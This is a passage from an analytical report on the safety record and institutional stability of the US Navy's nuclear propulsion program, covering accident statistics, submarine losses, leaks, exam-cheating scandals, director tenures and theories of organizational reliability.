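A long run without accidents is evidence of safety, but it is easy to overestimate its strength. If every reactor has the same small chance of an accident each year, λ, and accidents happen independently, the probability of N reactor-years without one is e^(−λN). With a 5 percent cutoff, the highest accident rate that is still plausible is the natural logarithm of 20 divided by N, or about 3/N. At any higher rate, the program would have had less than a 5 percent chance of its clean record.

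In 2003 the program had 103 reactors and had run for 5,400 reactor-years without an accident. That put the upper bound on the accident rate at about 0.00056 per reactor-year, or one accident every 17 or 18 years across the fleet. After 21 more years without an accident, the total was 7,600 reactor-years. The bound per reactor had fallen by less than a third, to about 0.00039, or one accident every 26 years across 97 reactors.

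This is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true rate is probably much lower. If the fleet averaged one accident every 113 years, the program would have had an even chance of reaching today without any. That is still a surprisingly high accident rate to be consistent with such a famous record.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for civilian power reactors is less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The Navy would need about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that its reactors meet this benchmark. At the fleet's present size, that would take another 230 years. Anyone who believes today that naval reactors are much safer than the benchmark is relying on the plants' design, the training and the inspections, not the accident count.

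The calculation also treats all reactor-years as equal, although naval reactors spend much of their lives shut down in port or running well below full power. The early plants and their operators also differed from today's. Almost none of this experience involves battle damage, although surviving it is one of the Navy's main requirements for a reactor. And the calculation can't predict what would happen if a future director lowered the standards.

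### Comparisons with other reactors

American power companies run 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The civilian industry has accumulated very roughly 5,000 reactor-years. In 1966 some fuel melted at Fermi 1, an experimental power reactor near Detroit, and in 1979 about half of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The Navy's clean record, which people often contrast with Three Mile Island, is weak evidence that naval reactors are safer, because the comparison is between one accident and none. If naval and civilian reactors were equally dangerous, a single accident among them would have had about a 40 percent chance of happening at a civilian plant. If Fermi 1 counts as a second accident, the chance that both would happen at civilian plants is still about 16 percent.

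A large power station's reactor produces at least five times as much power as the biggest naval reactor and runs near full power for months, so it contains far more fission products and gives off far more heat after a shutdown. The Navy can also pick its operators and pay for large safety margins without worrying about the price of electricity. On the other hand, its reactors have to meet the demands of a warship.

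The US Army's program of small reactors for remote bases is in some ways a closer comparison, since the same Atomic Energy Commission oversaw both it and Rickover's program. On January 3, 1961, three men were reassembling the control-rod machinery of SL-1, an Army reactor in the Idaho desert, when one of them pulled the central rod up much too far by hand. The power surged within milliseconds, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three.

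The reactor should never have been designed so that a single rod could do that. The Army also kept using it for months while its rods were sticking. SL-1 shows that military discipline and a small reactor aren't enough to prevent an accident. But the Army built only a handful of reactors, several of them one of a kind, and never had Rickover's money or staff. It gave up the program in the 1970s.

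The Soviet Navy is the most useful comparison, because it used reactors for the same purpose and in larger numbers. In July 1961 the submarine K-19 lost coolant from one of its reactors in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no working backup cooling system, so men went into the reactor compartment to weld one together, and eight died of radiation within weeks. In May 1968 fuel overheated in the liquid-metal reactor of K-27, and nine sailors died. In August 1985 workers refueling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted the reactor's lid too high, and the control rods came up with it. The reactor exploded, killing ten people and contaminating the bay.

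The comparison is unfair to the Soviet crews, who often had to sail in badly built boats with deadlines set by politicians. But it is good evidence that running hundreds of reactors at sea without an accident takes more than luck. The K-431 refueling accident also shows why miles steamed is a bad measure of safety, since the submarine was tied up at the time.

The Soviet government hid the K-19 accident for almost thirty years, so a lack of reported accidents doesn't prove that a navy had none. An accident of that size would probably have been harder to hide in the United States, with its freer press, inquisitive Congress and many former sailors who could talk about it.

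### Thresher and Scorpion

The US Navy has lost two nuclear submarines and counts neither loss as a reactor accident. The first, USS Thresher, sank on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. It was southeast of Maine, in water 8,500 feet deep, doing a deep-diving test after months in the shipyard at Portsmouth.

The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint had most likely failed in Thresher's engine room, spraying seawater over electrical equipment and causing the reactor to shut down automatically. Without propulsion, the crew couldn't drive the submarine to the surface. They tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes. The submarine sank until water pressure crushed it.

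Bruce Rule, a retired Navy acoustics analyst, later argued from recordings made by the Navy's underwater listening system that an electrical failure had stopped the reactor's coolant pumps first, and that there was no serious flooding until the hull collapsed. In either version, the reactor shut down as designed, and the loss of power helped kill everyone on board.

At the time, restarting a reactor took several minutes, and procedures required the crew to shut off steam to the engines to keep the plant hot. Naval Reactors later changed these procedures so that crews could restart faster and use the remaining heat to reach the surface. The old procedures protected the reactor well but did too little to protect the rest of the submarine.

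The larger response was SUBSAFE, a certification program the Navy set up within the year. It covers the hull, the systems exposed to sea pressure, and the equipment a crew needs to recover from flooding. The inquiry had found that about 14 percent of the 145 brazed pipe joints the shipyard tested on Thresher were below standard, and that the yard left most of the others untested. Under SUBSAFE, a yard must produce a record of what each critical part is made of, who installed it and who inspected it. The Navy treats a part without a record as defective, even if it looks perfect. Auditors from outside the yard check the work, and a submarine without a certificate may not dive to its full depth.

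Naval Sea Systems Command runs SUBSAFE, while Naval Reactors keeps responsibility for the reactor plant. Under SUBSAFE, engineers and project managers need the agreement of a separate safety office, an arrangement that Naval Reactors avoids.

SUBSAFE's results are easier to interpret than the reactor record, because losses can be compared before and after the program began. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 20 more since 1963, but it has never lost a submarine with a SUBSAFE certificate. SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole difference, because the boats of the 1920s were primitive. It also had a hard test in January 2005, when USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at full speed. The collision killed one sailor and injured most of the crew, but the inner hull held, the reactor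 kept working, and the submarine reached Guam under its own power.

USS Scorpion sank southwest of the Azores on May 22, 1968, with 99 men aboard. It lacked full SUBSAFE certification because the Navy had postponed some of the work to get it back to sea sooner. The cause of the sinking is unknown, and the Navy's inquiry reached no firm conclusion. The main theories involve a faulty torpedo, a battery explosion, or flooding, and none of them starts with a reactor failure.

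Survey ships have returned to both wrecks several times, most recently in 1998. They found a little radioactive cobalt from the coolant in the sediment, but no sign of a leak from the fuel (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*). The highest reading was less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. This is impressive evidence of the fuel's durability, given the destruction of the ships and thirty years in seawater. Nobody appears to have sampled either site in the 28 years since.

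### Leaks

Naval reactors have had small coolant leaks, which are distinct from fuel damage. In April 1973 the submarine Guardfish leaked reactor coolant while submerged in the Pacific off the northwest coast. According to lists that anti-nuclear researchers compiled in the 1980s, the crew surfaced, aired out the boat, and sent four men to a naval hospital for monitoring. Little else about the leak is public.

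Japanese authorities take their own radioactivity measurements when American nuclear ships visit. In May 1968, Japanese monitors at Sasebo found radioactivity at 10 to 20 times its usual level near the submarine Swordfish. American officials denied that the submarine was the source, but the Japanese government demanded better assurances before it would welcome more visits.

The leak found on the submarine Houston in 2008 did much more political than physical damage. That July, water from a valve splashed a sailor's leg during maintenance at Pearl Harbor, and the Navy realized that the valve had been seeping. On August 1 it announced that Houston might have leaked radioactivity over the previous few months, during which the submarine had visited Japan. It put the amount at about half a microcurie, too little to hurt anybody. Within a week it had moved the start of the leak back to June 2006.

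Even so, the timing was bad, because the Navy was about to base a nuclear-powered carrier in Japan for the first time. The monitoring had also missed a leak for two years, probably because it was small.

The Navy says that since 1971 its nuclear ships and their support facilities have released, in total, less than 0.002 curie a year within 12 miles of shore. Houston's half microcurie would be one four-thousandth of that. The total includes only long-lived substances that emit gamma rays, so it omits tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The ships release up to 200 curies of tritium a year, nearly all of it far out at sea. Mueller and colleagues defend this by noting that the oceans already hold about 45 million curies of tritium and that a single power station releases more in a year than the entire fleet. In 2025 the program took about 1,300 sediment samples from American harbors and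 found no cobalt from its reactors in any of them.

### False records and cheating

The most worrying failures are probably those in which people lied, because nearly everything else in the system depends on honest records. Sailors are supposed to check the chemistry of a reactor's cooling water regularly, since the wrong chemistry slowly corrodes the metal. In September 2007 examiners found that the crew of USS Hampton had skipped these checks for more than a month and invented the results. The Navy removed the captain in October and punished several of the crew. Its investigation also found cheating on operators' exams.

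The skipped checks didn't damage the reactor, and inspectors caught the problem. But several people who worked together had agreed to hide it, and the ordinary supervision on board didn't stop them, which shows that requiring several signatures on a record helps only if at least one signer is willing to refuse.

In 2010 the Navy found cheating on another submarine, USS Memphis, where sailors had passed around the answers to a training exam. The Navy disciplined about a tenth of the crew and later removed the captain.

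The biggest known cheating case involved instructors at the Charleston training site. In February 2014 the Navy announced that about 20 senior enlisted sailors there had probably cheated on the written exam to qualify as engineering watch supervisors, who direct the crew running the training reactor. By August, 78 sailors were under suspicion and the Navy was expelling at least 34 of them. Sailors had been passing around the answers on discs and memory sticks since at least 2007.

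Admiral John Richardson, then the director, said the reactors had stayed safe because the examination was only one of many checks on an operator. That is plausible, since these sailors had already qualified at sea and also had to pass practical and oral tests. It is harder to explain how cheating could go on for seven years at one of the most heavily inspected schools in the Navy. No inspector found it, and it was exposed only when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it.

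That sailor counts in the program's favor, as does the decision to announce the scandal within days. But the case suggests that the program's inspectors are better at finding faulty equipment and sloppy paperwork than at finding a group of people who protect one another. Cheating could therefore exist elsewhere, and the program's high examination standards may even encourage it, because sailors who are short of sleep have to keep passing tests.

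Suppliers have lied too. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist, pleaded guilty to faking strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. She had faked them for more than thirty years at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington. She apparently didn't do it for money, and she told investigators that one of the tests, at −100°F, was "stupid". The castings weren't part of the reactor, but they fell under SUBSAFE, whose auditors check records and had accepted the false ones.

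### Problems since 2024

In September 2024 the Newport News shipyard told the Navy that some welders had knowingly broken welding rules. The Navy later counted 26 affected ships. Most were still under construction, but three were in service, including a submarine named after Rickover. The Navy said at first that the welds were not in critical places and that the ships were safe to operate. Even so, welders had habitually ignored procedures at one of the only two yards that build nuclear ships, where Naval Reactors has its own representatives.

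Audits in 2026 have dealt more with money and delay than with reactor safety. GAO, for example, expects 15 attack submarines to reach the end of their service between fiscal years 2026 and 2030 and then wait at a pier because no dry dock is free for defueling. Together they could wait more than 14,000 days. A shut-down reactor at a pier isn't very dangerous, but it still needs a trained crew, and the Navy is short of shipyard space for submarines it wants to keep.

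Another audit examined the cleanup of the program's four Energy Department sites, which Naval Reactors estimates will cost $6.5 billion. In April 2026 Houston told the Senate it would cost about $7 billion. The auditors thought Naval Reactors could save billions of dollars and 15 years by handing more of the work to the department's cleanup office, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). The bill covers old buildings and reactors as well as contaminated ground, so its size does not contradict the claim that the program has done no harm to the environment. But it is still a cost of the program that the slogans about safe miles leave out.

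Serious industrial accidents seem to be rare at the program's own sites. The Department of Energy has had to investigate only two events there since 2004, most recently in 2016, when a firefighter fell about 20 feet from a ladder during a training exercise.

### Who checks the record

Nearly all the figures for doses, injuries and releases come from the program. Its staff write the annual reports, and the director approves them. When Houston (2024) assured the Senate that the program had kept up its "focused, regulatory oversight", he referred the senators to those reports. For civilian reactors, the companies send each worker's dose to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff and contractors publish the totals, most recently in *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026). Outside regulators have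 no such power over the Navy's reactors.

Outside reviews of parts of the program have been favorable. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, examined the Portsmouth shipyard. It found the dose records complete and the chance of unreported accidents "extremely small". In 1991 congressional auditors finished a 14-month review of the program's Energy Department sites. They concluded that the laboratories measured and reported doses accurately, and that doses were lower than at commercial plants or elsewhere in the department. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed American harbors and agreed with the Navy's measurements.

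These checks are real evidence, but they are old and narrow. As its main examples of outside scrutiny of its radiation controls, the program still cites the 1983 review, which covered one shipyard, and the 1991 review, which covered no warships. The program says the agency did the harbor surveys "previously". More recent audits, like those of 2026, have mostly been about whether the Navy is spending its money well.

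The program's reporting of injury claims has been mostly honest but still misleading. Its main table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury over the program's history, of which 73 succeeded. Earlier editions missed 43 of those 73 because the Department of Veterans Affairs had given the program incomplete data. The program discovered the problem in 2020 and added the missing claims.

Then, in 2023, the program stopped adding new veterans' claims to the table. In 2025, veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128, more than the total for the program's previous history. Mueller and colleagues explain in a footnote that the awards had no scientific basis. They are probably right about most of them, since 89 percent of these veterans had a lifetime dose of less than 1 rem, and a 2022 law had made the department more generous. The program deserves some credit for printing the numbers in the footnote,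 but a reader who looks only at the table would think that claims had almost stopped. The office that left the claims out is also the one the veterans accuse of harming them.

The claim that there has never been a major reactor accident is very likely true, because such an accident would be hard to conceal. The program can't hide a missing submarine, and a core that melted in port would spread fission products that foreign laboratories could detect. Many of the program's former operators now have reasons to seek compensation, but none has produced convincing evidence of a hidden meltdown.

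There is much less public evidence on how close the program has come to a reactor accident. Civilian operators have to report significant faults to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which publishes the reports and estimates how near each serious event came to damaging the core, so outsiders can judge safety without waiting for a disaster. The Navy collects the same kind of information from its captains and studies it closely, but keeps nearly all of it classified, partly because it would reveal to an enemy how the ships work. Outsiders therefore lack the best data on naval reactor safety and have to rely on the 3/N bound.

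## What kept the program steady when administrations changed?

The program has been remarkably steady, judging by who has run it, for how long, and which of its rules have changed. Outsiders can see these things, but not how often a naval reactor has come close to an accident. The program has also lost several things that its directors badly wanted to keep.

### Eight directors in 78 years

The table starts in February 1949, when Rickover first held posts on both sides of the program. Each director's row gives the number of presidents, energy secretaries and Navy secretaries who held office during any part of that director's tenure, excluding acting officials. Anyone who overlapped with two directors is counted in both rows but only once in the bottom row. Energy secretaries are counted from 1977, when the Department of Energy was created.

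| Director | In office | Years | Presidents | Energy secretaries | Navy secretaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyman Rickover | Feb 1949 – Feb 1982 | 33.0 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| Kinnaird McKee | Feb 1982 – Oct 1988 | 6.7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bruce DeMars | Oct 1988 – Sept 1996 | 7.9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Frank Bowman | Sept 1996 – Nov 2004 | 8.1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Kirkland Donald | Nov 2004 – Nov 2012 | 8.0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
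| John Richardson | Nov 2012 – Aug 2015 | 2.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Frank Caldwell | Aug 2015 – Jan 2024 | 8.4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| William Houston | Jan 2024 – present | 2.9 so far | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All eight | | | 14 | 17 | 30 |

Navy secretaries have served about two and a half years on average, and energy secretaries about three. The six former directors who served under the charter averaged seven years. A typical director has therefore worked with about three secretaries in each department, and has usually known far more about reactors than any of them.

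McKee chose to leave about 15 months before his eight years were up. He told the Naval Historical Foundation that he wanted Congress to have funded the new Seawolf submarine, and his successor to be in place, before the 1988 presidential election. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars succeeded him 17 days before the vote. McKee had settled on DeMars years earlier and had urged the Navy to keep him free for the job. DeMars had once refused a Navy secretary's order to alter a promotion board's list, because the law didn't allow it, and McKee counted this in his favor.

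The eight-year term also kept the next handovers close to presidential elections. DeMars, Bowman and Donald left in 1996, 2004 and 2012, each within six weeks of an election. Every new president in that period inherited a director with at least three and a half years left to serve.

The eight-year term is usual but not guaranteed. In 2015, Barack Obama promoted Richardson to lead the Navy after less than three years in the job.

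Richardson's successor, Frank Caldwell, stayed about five months past the end of his term. Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* reports that the administration nominated William Houston in May 2023, while Senator Tommy Tuberville was blocking all military promotions. Tuberville was protesting a Pentagon policy that helped service members travel for abortions. The Senate confirmed Houston that December, and he took over the next month, according to Exchange Monitor's *Houston takes over top post at Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. If he serves a full term, he will stay until January 2032, and Donald Trump will have spent eight years as president without choosing a director.

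### The 1970s reorganizations and the first succession

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Rickover's civilian office moved intact, first to the Energy Research and Development Administration in January 1975 and then to the new Department of Energy in October 1977. The 1977 law transferred the Division of Naval Reactors by name, along with its responsibility for research, design, health and safety (U.S. Code, *Naval reactor and military application programs*). Congress had written the office into law five years before Reagan signed the charter, but it had done nothing to protect the person in charge.

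Rickover was also lucky that the president who signed that law, Jimmy Carter, had worked for him as a young officer. By McKee's account, Carter liked to describe himself as a former member of Rickover's staff. And the moves affected only half of the program, because Rickover's Navy office stayed where it was.

Replacing Rickover in 1982 was a harder test, but the staff did not walk out as feared, and his successor, McKee, put staff losses at "almost zero". A few younger people left, and Rickover's deputy soon took another job in the Department of Energy. McKee kept 22 section heads in place and, like Rickover, had more than fifty people reporting directly to him.

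McKee changed many of the program's methods but not who decided what. He kept Rickover's conservative designs, thorough training and strict attention to procedures, and NR-HA's *Kinnaird R. McKee* praises him for it. But he started adding simulators to the training, which Rickover had opposed, and simplified the procedures for emergencies at sea. He built a control center at headquarters so that engineers could help with a reactor problem anywhere in the world. His staff used an old missile submarine to find out what really happens in a major steam leak. Rickover had let cooperation with the Royal Navy lapse, and McKee revived it by writing an agreement and signing it with his British counterpart, which annoyed some of their superiors.

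### The Clinton appointees and the cuts of the 1990s

McKee made the clearest public claim that the charter had stopped anyone from changing the program. In 2000 he said that political appointees in the Clinton administration had tried to alter parts of it soon after taking office, but "ran up against the law". He added that the law had carried the program through the "mischief" that sometimes follows a change of administration.

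McKee didn't name the appointees or say what they wanted to change. He had retired more than four years before Clinton took office, so he presumably heard the story from people who were still there. He had helped write the charter, and he disliked the Clinton administration, which he accused in the same interview of letting sensitive technology leave the country. His story is still plausible, because an appointee who tried to hand the radiation standards to another office, for example, would have found that the charter assigned them to the director. But without knowing what the appointees wanted, we can't tell whether the law stopped a serious attack on safety or a minor change to the organization chart.

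The law did nothing to prevent cuts. The Navy had planned to build 29 Seawolf submarines. In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush tried to end the class after the first, but Congress saved the second. Clinton, whose administration McKee accused of mischief, nevertheless approved a third, mainly to keep the submarine industry alive.

The rest of the program shrank as well. The Navy went from nearly 100 attack submarines in the late 1980s to about 55 in 2000. Between 1993 and 1999 it retired all nine of its nuclear-powered cruisers, and it has never built another. Naval Reactors shut down six of its eight land-based prototypes between 1989 and 1996. Its civilian work had already ended. Under Rickover, engineers had run the Shippingport power station on a core that bred its own fuel, which many people had thought impossible with ordinary water as the coolant. No power company wanted the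 design, so McKee closed the plant.

Some of the losses affected how the program worked as well as its size. In 1986 Congress made a tour alongside the other services a condition of promotion to admiral. McKee won an exemption for nuclear-trained officers and DeMars preserved it, but it had ended by 2000. McKee complained that the Navy now had to shorten officers' tours in nuclear ships to fit in these postings. The charter gives the director a say in who operates a reactor, but it didn't stop Congress from changing how long those officers spend at sea.

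The program has also had to accept stricter rules than it wanted. Naval Reactors thought it best to dispose of an old submarine by removing the fuel, sealing the reactor compartment and sinking the hull in the deep ocean. This was politically impossible, so the shipyard cuts out the compartment and sends it by barge for burial at Hanford in Washington State. McKee thought this added about $20 million to the cost of disposing of each submarine, with no benefit to safety.

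Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 1999, after allegations that China had stolen nuclear weapon designs. It protected the naval program's charter by explicitly exempting it from the rest of the act, according to the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*. President Clinton disliked the NNSA's independence and told his energy secretary, Bill Richardson, to run the agency himself at first. The naval program's director, Frank Bowman, got a new superior during this dispute but kept the same powers, and he stayed for another five years.

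### Firings and a submarine czar, 2025–2026

The officials around the director have changed unusually fast since Trump returned to office. The director reports to the chief of naval operations, and Trump fired the one in office, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, in February 2025. Admiral Daryl Caudle succeeded her (Ceder, 2025, *Senate confirms new top Navy leader, vice chief for Space Force*). The administration fired the Navy secretary, John Phelan, in April 2026. Hung Cao filled in, and Seapower Magazine's *Acting SECNAV Appoints Rear Adm. Jonathan Rucker to Lead PAE Maritime* (2026) still called him acting secretary in November, two months after Trump announced his nomination.

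The changes also reached lower posts. Rebecca Gassler lost her job as head of the Navy's drone program after eight months (Barrett, 2026, *Navy removes the head of its drone program*). Naval Sea Systems Command, which houses the director's Navy office, also got an acting commander in August 2026, after an ordinary retirement (Jamison, 2026, *Pete Small Named Acting NAVSEA Commander After Downey Retirement*).

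Houston has stayed in the job through all of this. In April 2026 he told the Senate that he was in his third year and still interviewed hundreds of officer candidates himself. He had also led the sea trials of two submarines in 2025, much as Rickover used to.

There is no public sign that anyone has tried to remove the director, so the charter can't be credited with keeping him in office. Its protection may also be weaker at the moment than it looks. Removing a director takes the agreement of two secretaries, and an acting secretary can generally use the powers of the office. An acting secretary who is waiting for the president to make the job permanent has a reason not to refuse a request from the president.

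The reorganization of submarine building came closer to Houston's own work. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo creating a "submarine czar", a three-star officer with a four-year term. *Pentagon Wants 3-Star Sub Czar to Lead All New Construction Programs* (LaGrone, 2025) reports that the czar would answer to the deputy secretary of defense and take over the submarine program offices from the Navy. The memo followed a review by a retired admiral who worked for BWXT, the company that makes naval reactors. Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher took the job in February 2026.

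Accounts of Gaucher's powers differ. The U.S. Navy's *Vice Admiral Robert M. "Rob" Gaucher* describes him as responsible for "all acquisition and sustainment" of American submarines. Lyons-Burt (2026), in *Navy's First Submarine 'Czar' VADM Rob Gaucher to Keynote 2026 Navy Summit*, goes further, reporting an adviser's remark that Gaucher controls requirements, contracting, safety and technical decisions. But the Naval Submarine League's *New Navy Sub Czar, Air Boss Confirmed by Senate* (2026) describes his role as limited to "non-nuclear production", and LaGrone reported that he was to work with the director of Naval Reactors. The narrower account is almost certainly right about the reactor plant, because the charter makes the director responsible for its design, purchasing and safety, and a defense secretary can't change that with a memo.

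Gaucher can still put pressure on the director. His job is to get late submarines finished, and he has a direct line to the deputy secretary of defense, who has no part in appointing or removing the director. If they disagree about whether to delay a submarine for a reactor part, the director has the legal authority, but Gaucher has a powerful sponsor. So far they may have had little to disagree about. Breaking Defense's *Gaucher takes over submarine 'czar' role, overseeing Virginia, Columbia-class production* (2026) attributes the delays that led to his appointment to shortages of workers and parts, and reports that some Virginia-class boats were about three years behind. Houston expected all the reactor components for the first Columbia-class submarine to be at the shipyard by the end of 2026.

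The submarine offices and Naval Reactors work on the same boats with the same shipyards. The Pentagon took over the submarine offices that were running late, but not Naval Reactors. Its legal status may have protected it, but Naval Reactors also gave the Pentagon much less reason to interfere.

Congress moved the charter in December 2025, repealing section 2511 of title 50, which had kept the order in force, and putting its text into section 6102 of title 10, which covers the armed forces. This was probably housekeeping, so it isn't strong evidence that Congress still cares about the program. But it gave anyone who wanted to weaken the charter a convenient chance, and the wording didn't change.

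### Two theories of accidents

Stable leadership alone doesn't make a reactor safe. Since the 1980s, two groups of scholars have disagreed about whether any organization can run a dangerous technology for long without a disaster.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually fail, however well people run them. Interactions are complex if parts of the system can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. Coupling is tight if one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow thought nuclear power stations had both features, and he called their accidents "normal" because they follow from the design. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one makes the system more complex.

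On this view, the Navy should expect a serious reactor accident sooner or later. A new administration would make little difference unless it added pressure to cut costs or hurry, because it wouldn't change how the pumps and valves affect one another.

But Perrow's theory also suggests that naval reactors should be safer than most. Their simple design makes surprises less likely, and their wide margins loosen the coupling. The Navy's clean record might therefore support his theory, by showing that engineers can reduce the complexity and tight coupling he warned about.

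Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. They studied organizations that ran air traffic control, electric power and flight operations on aircraft carriers, and that had far fewer serious accidents than the danger would suggest. They called these high-reliability organizations. Their members trained constantly, checked one another's work and took small failures seriously. When things got busy, decisions passed to whoever knew the most, whatever their rank. According to this theory, an organization can stay safe for as long as its leaders put safety first and pay for it. A careless administration could do real harm, but probably slowly, as training and maintenance got worse.

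Paul Bierly, a former submarine officer, and J.-C. Spender applied these ideas to nuclear submarines in *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995). They argued that the submarines' reliability depends on culture as well as strict hierarchy and written procedures, because no set of procedures covers everything. The Navy chooses its crews carefully and trains them for a long time, so they come to share habits and expectations. A sailor who meets a problem the procedures don't cover can then act in a way the captain would approve of. Culture and formal rules support each other, so a boat can have tight central control and still rely on a junior sailor to speak up.

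If Bierly and Spender are right, much of the program's steadiness comes from its crews and schools, where each generation of operators trains the next and few meet a political appointee. But their study covers only one successful case, partly from the inside. Other navies also had hierarchies, procedures and proud crews, and the study doesn't measure how much difference culture made.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of how the United States had handled its nuclear weapons. No weapon had exploded by accident, which seemed to favor the optimists. But Sagan also found a series of alarming near misses and officials who had reasons to play them down, as Perrow would have expected. Nobody outside the Navy's program can do the same with its reactor files, because they are classified.

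The Navy's clean record is too short to show whether Sagan or the Berkeley theory is right, and the evidence from smaller failures is mixed. The cheating at Charleston fits Sagan's warning about concealment, but the willingness to report blown fuses and loose wires fits the Berkeley theory.

La Porte and Ann Keller later argued in *Assuring Institutional Constancy* (1996) that to keep a promise over several generations, an institution needs leaders who commit themselves publicly, enough money, a way of passing knowledge to new staff, and regulators and citizens who keep watch from outside. The naval program does well on the first three, but few outsiders watch it, so its constancy depends more than it should on the people inside.

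### Weighing the explanations

The safety regime is about three decades older than the law that protects it. Rickover already had his training prototypes, interviews and shipyard representatives in the 1950s, but Congress did not protect the charter until 1984. The law therefore could not have created these practices, though it may have preserved them.

It is harder to say how much the law has helped preserve the program. Before 1982, Rickover relied on his alliance with Congress to keep appointees away. After October 1984, his successors had the statute. In between, the program depended on an executive order, and the president who had signed it was still in office. No hostile administration has ever faced a director who had neither powerful allies nor a statute, so nobody knows what would have happened.

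Support in Congress has lasted longer than any one leader of the program. McKee had support from both Democrats and Republicans in the Senate from the start, and he remembered members asking whether he had requested enough money. The shipyards and laboratories employ tens of thousands of people in several states, which probably helped. Congress could repeal the program's charter at any time, so the statute itself depends partly on this support. But members usually deal with budgets and ships rather than technical details such as valves, and their support doesn't explain why engineers kept strict standards when nobody in Washington was checking.

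Steady military demand explains why the program still exists. The Army lost interest in its reactors and closed its program, while the Navy has wanted nuclear submarines continuously since the 1950s. But demand doesn't explain the program's safety standards. When demand fell after the Cold War, the program shrank but kept its radiation limit and continued to train on real reactors. The Soviet Navy wanted nuclear submarines at least as much, yet had several fatal reactor accidents.

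The same comparison suggests that fear of the hazard is not a complete explanation. Soviet officers had good reason to fear a reactor, and so did the three men at the Army's SL-1. Fear probably helps more politically, because loosening a reactor standard would save an administration very little and an accident afterward could ruin it. Most appointees would also rather spend their time on something else.

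A mature technology makes it easier to keep old rules. The Navy has built only water-cooled reactors since it gave up on sodium in the 1950s, so many of the reasons behind a rule from that time still apply. An engineer who wants to relax such a rule has to argue against decades of experience with similar plants. Maturity can help explain why the regime lasted, but it doesn't explain where the regime came from, because Rickover imposed his discipline when the technology was new.

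It is hard to tell how much long tenure and joint authority steadied the program, because it has rarely lacked either. A director who stays for eight years can outlast an unfriendly secretary, and one who works for two departments can often get help from the other. Richardson's short tenure did no visible harm, but his successor had come up through the same program and spent four years reporting to Richardson, who had become the Navy's top officer. A real test would require a director to leave early and be replaced by an outsider, which has never happened.

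The program's influence over who leads it may be the least appreciated reason it stayed steady. Every director since Rickover has been a submarine officer who trained in the program, and McKee more or less picked DeMars. At Houston's change of command, Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro spoke of a "small, storied club of leaders", according to the U.S. Navy's *Secretary Del Toro Presides Over Naval Reactors Change of Command* (2024). Most of the engineers also join young and stay for many years, in what Houston calls a "career-for-life model". An appointee who wanted a different kind of director would have trouble finding a qualified candidate who didn't already believe in how the program works.

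The program's graduates also end up in the jobs that oversee it. Six of the 13 chiefs of naval operations the Senate has confirmed since 1982, including Caudle, were nuclear submariners. Admiral James Watkins, who had trained under Rickover and telephoned McKee in 1981 to offer him Rickover's job, became secretary of energy in 1989. For almost four years, he was one of the two secretaries who could jointly remove the director. No law requires that overseers come from the program, and those who do share many of its assumptions.

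The most likely explanation is that the staff created the standards and passed them on, while the charter, the second department and Congress discouraged outsiders from interfering. It is unclear how much discouragement outsiders needed. The public record of more than forty years under the charter contains very little evidence on this beyond McKee's brief story about the Clinton appointees. As far as is publicly known, no president has ever asked the two secretaries to remove a director.

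## What happened when other organizations copied the model?

Three American attempts to copy the naval program each took a different part of it. Congress gave the NNSA, which looks after nuclear weapons, some of the program's legal protection. NASA gave its engineers technical authority independent of its project managers. The companies that own nuclear power stations hired retired nuclear submariners to organize the companies' inspections of one another's plants. The results give a rough idea of which parts work without the rest.

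### The NNSA and the legal form

In early 1999 newspapers reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, possibly from the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. In May a House committee concluded that the thefts covered every warhead then in the arsenal. Los Alamos fired a scientist named Wen Ho Lee, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret files. By then Congress had reorganized the laboratories.

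President Clinton had asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, to review the laboratories' security. The Rudman panel's report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), was more cautious about the spying than the House committee, noting that the leaked information had been available to many other offices and contractors for over a decade. It was much harsher about management. Clinton had ordered the Department of Energy to improve its defenses against spies in 1998, but the department took more than a year to send the laboratories a plan. One laboratory was told to monitor outgoing email for security lapses but checked only the messages, not the attachments.

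Rudman (1999), in *Testimony of The Honorable Warren Rudman*, counted about a hundred critical reports in 20 years. Energy secretaries stayed two and a half years on average, and the staff had learned to wait for them to leave. Like Naval Reactors, the laboratories had kept their habits through one administration after another, but those habits included a low regard for security, so insulating an organization from political change protects a bad culture as well as a good one.

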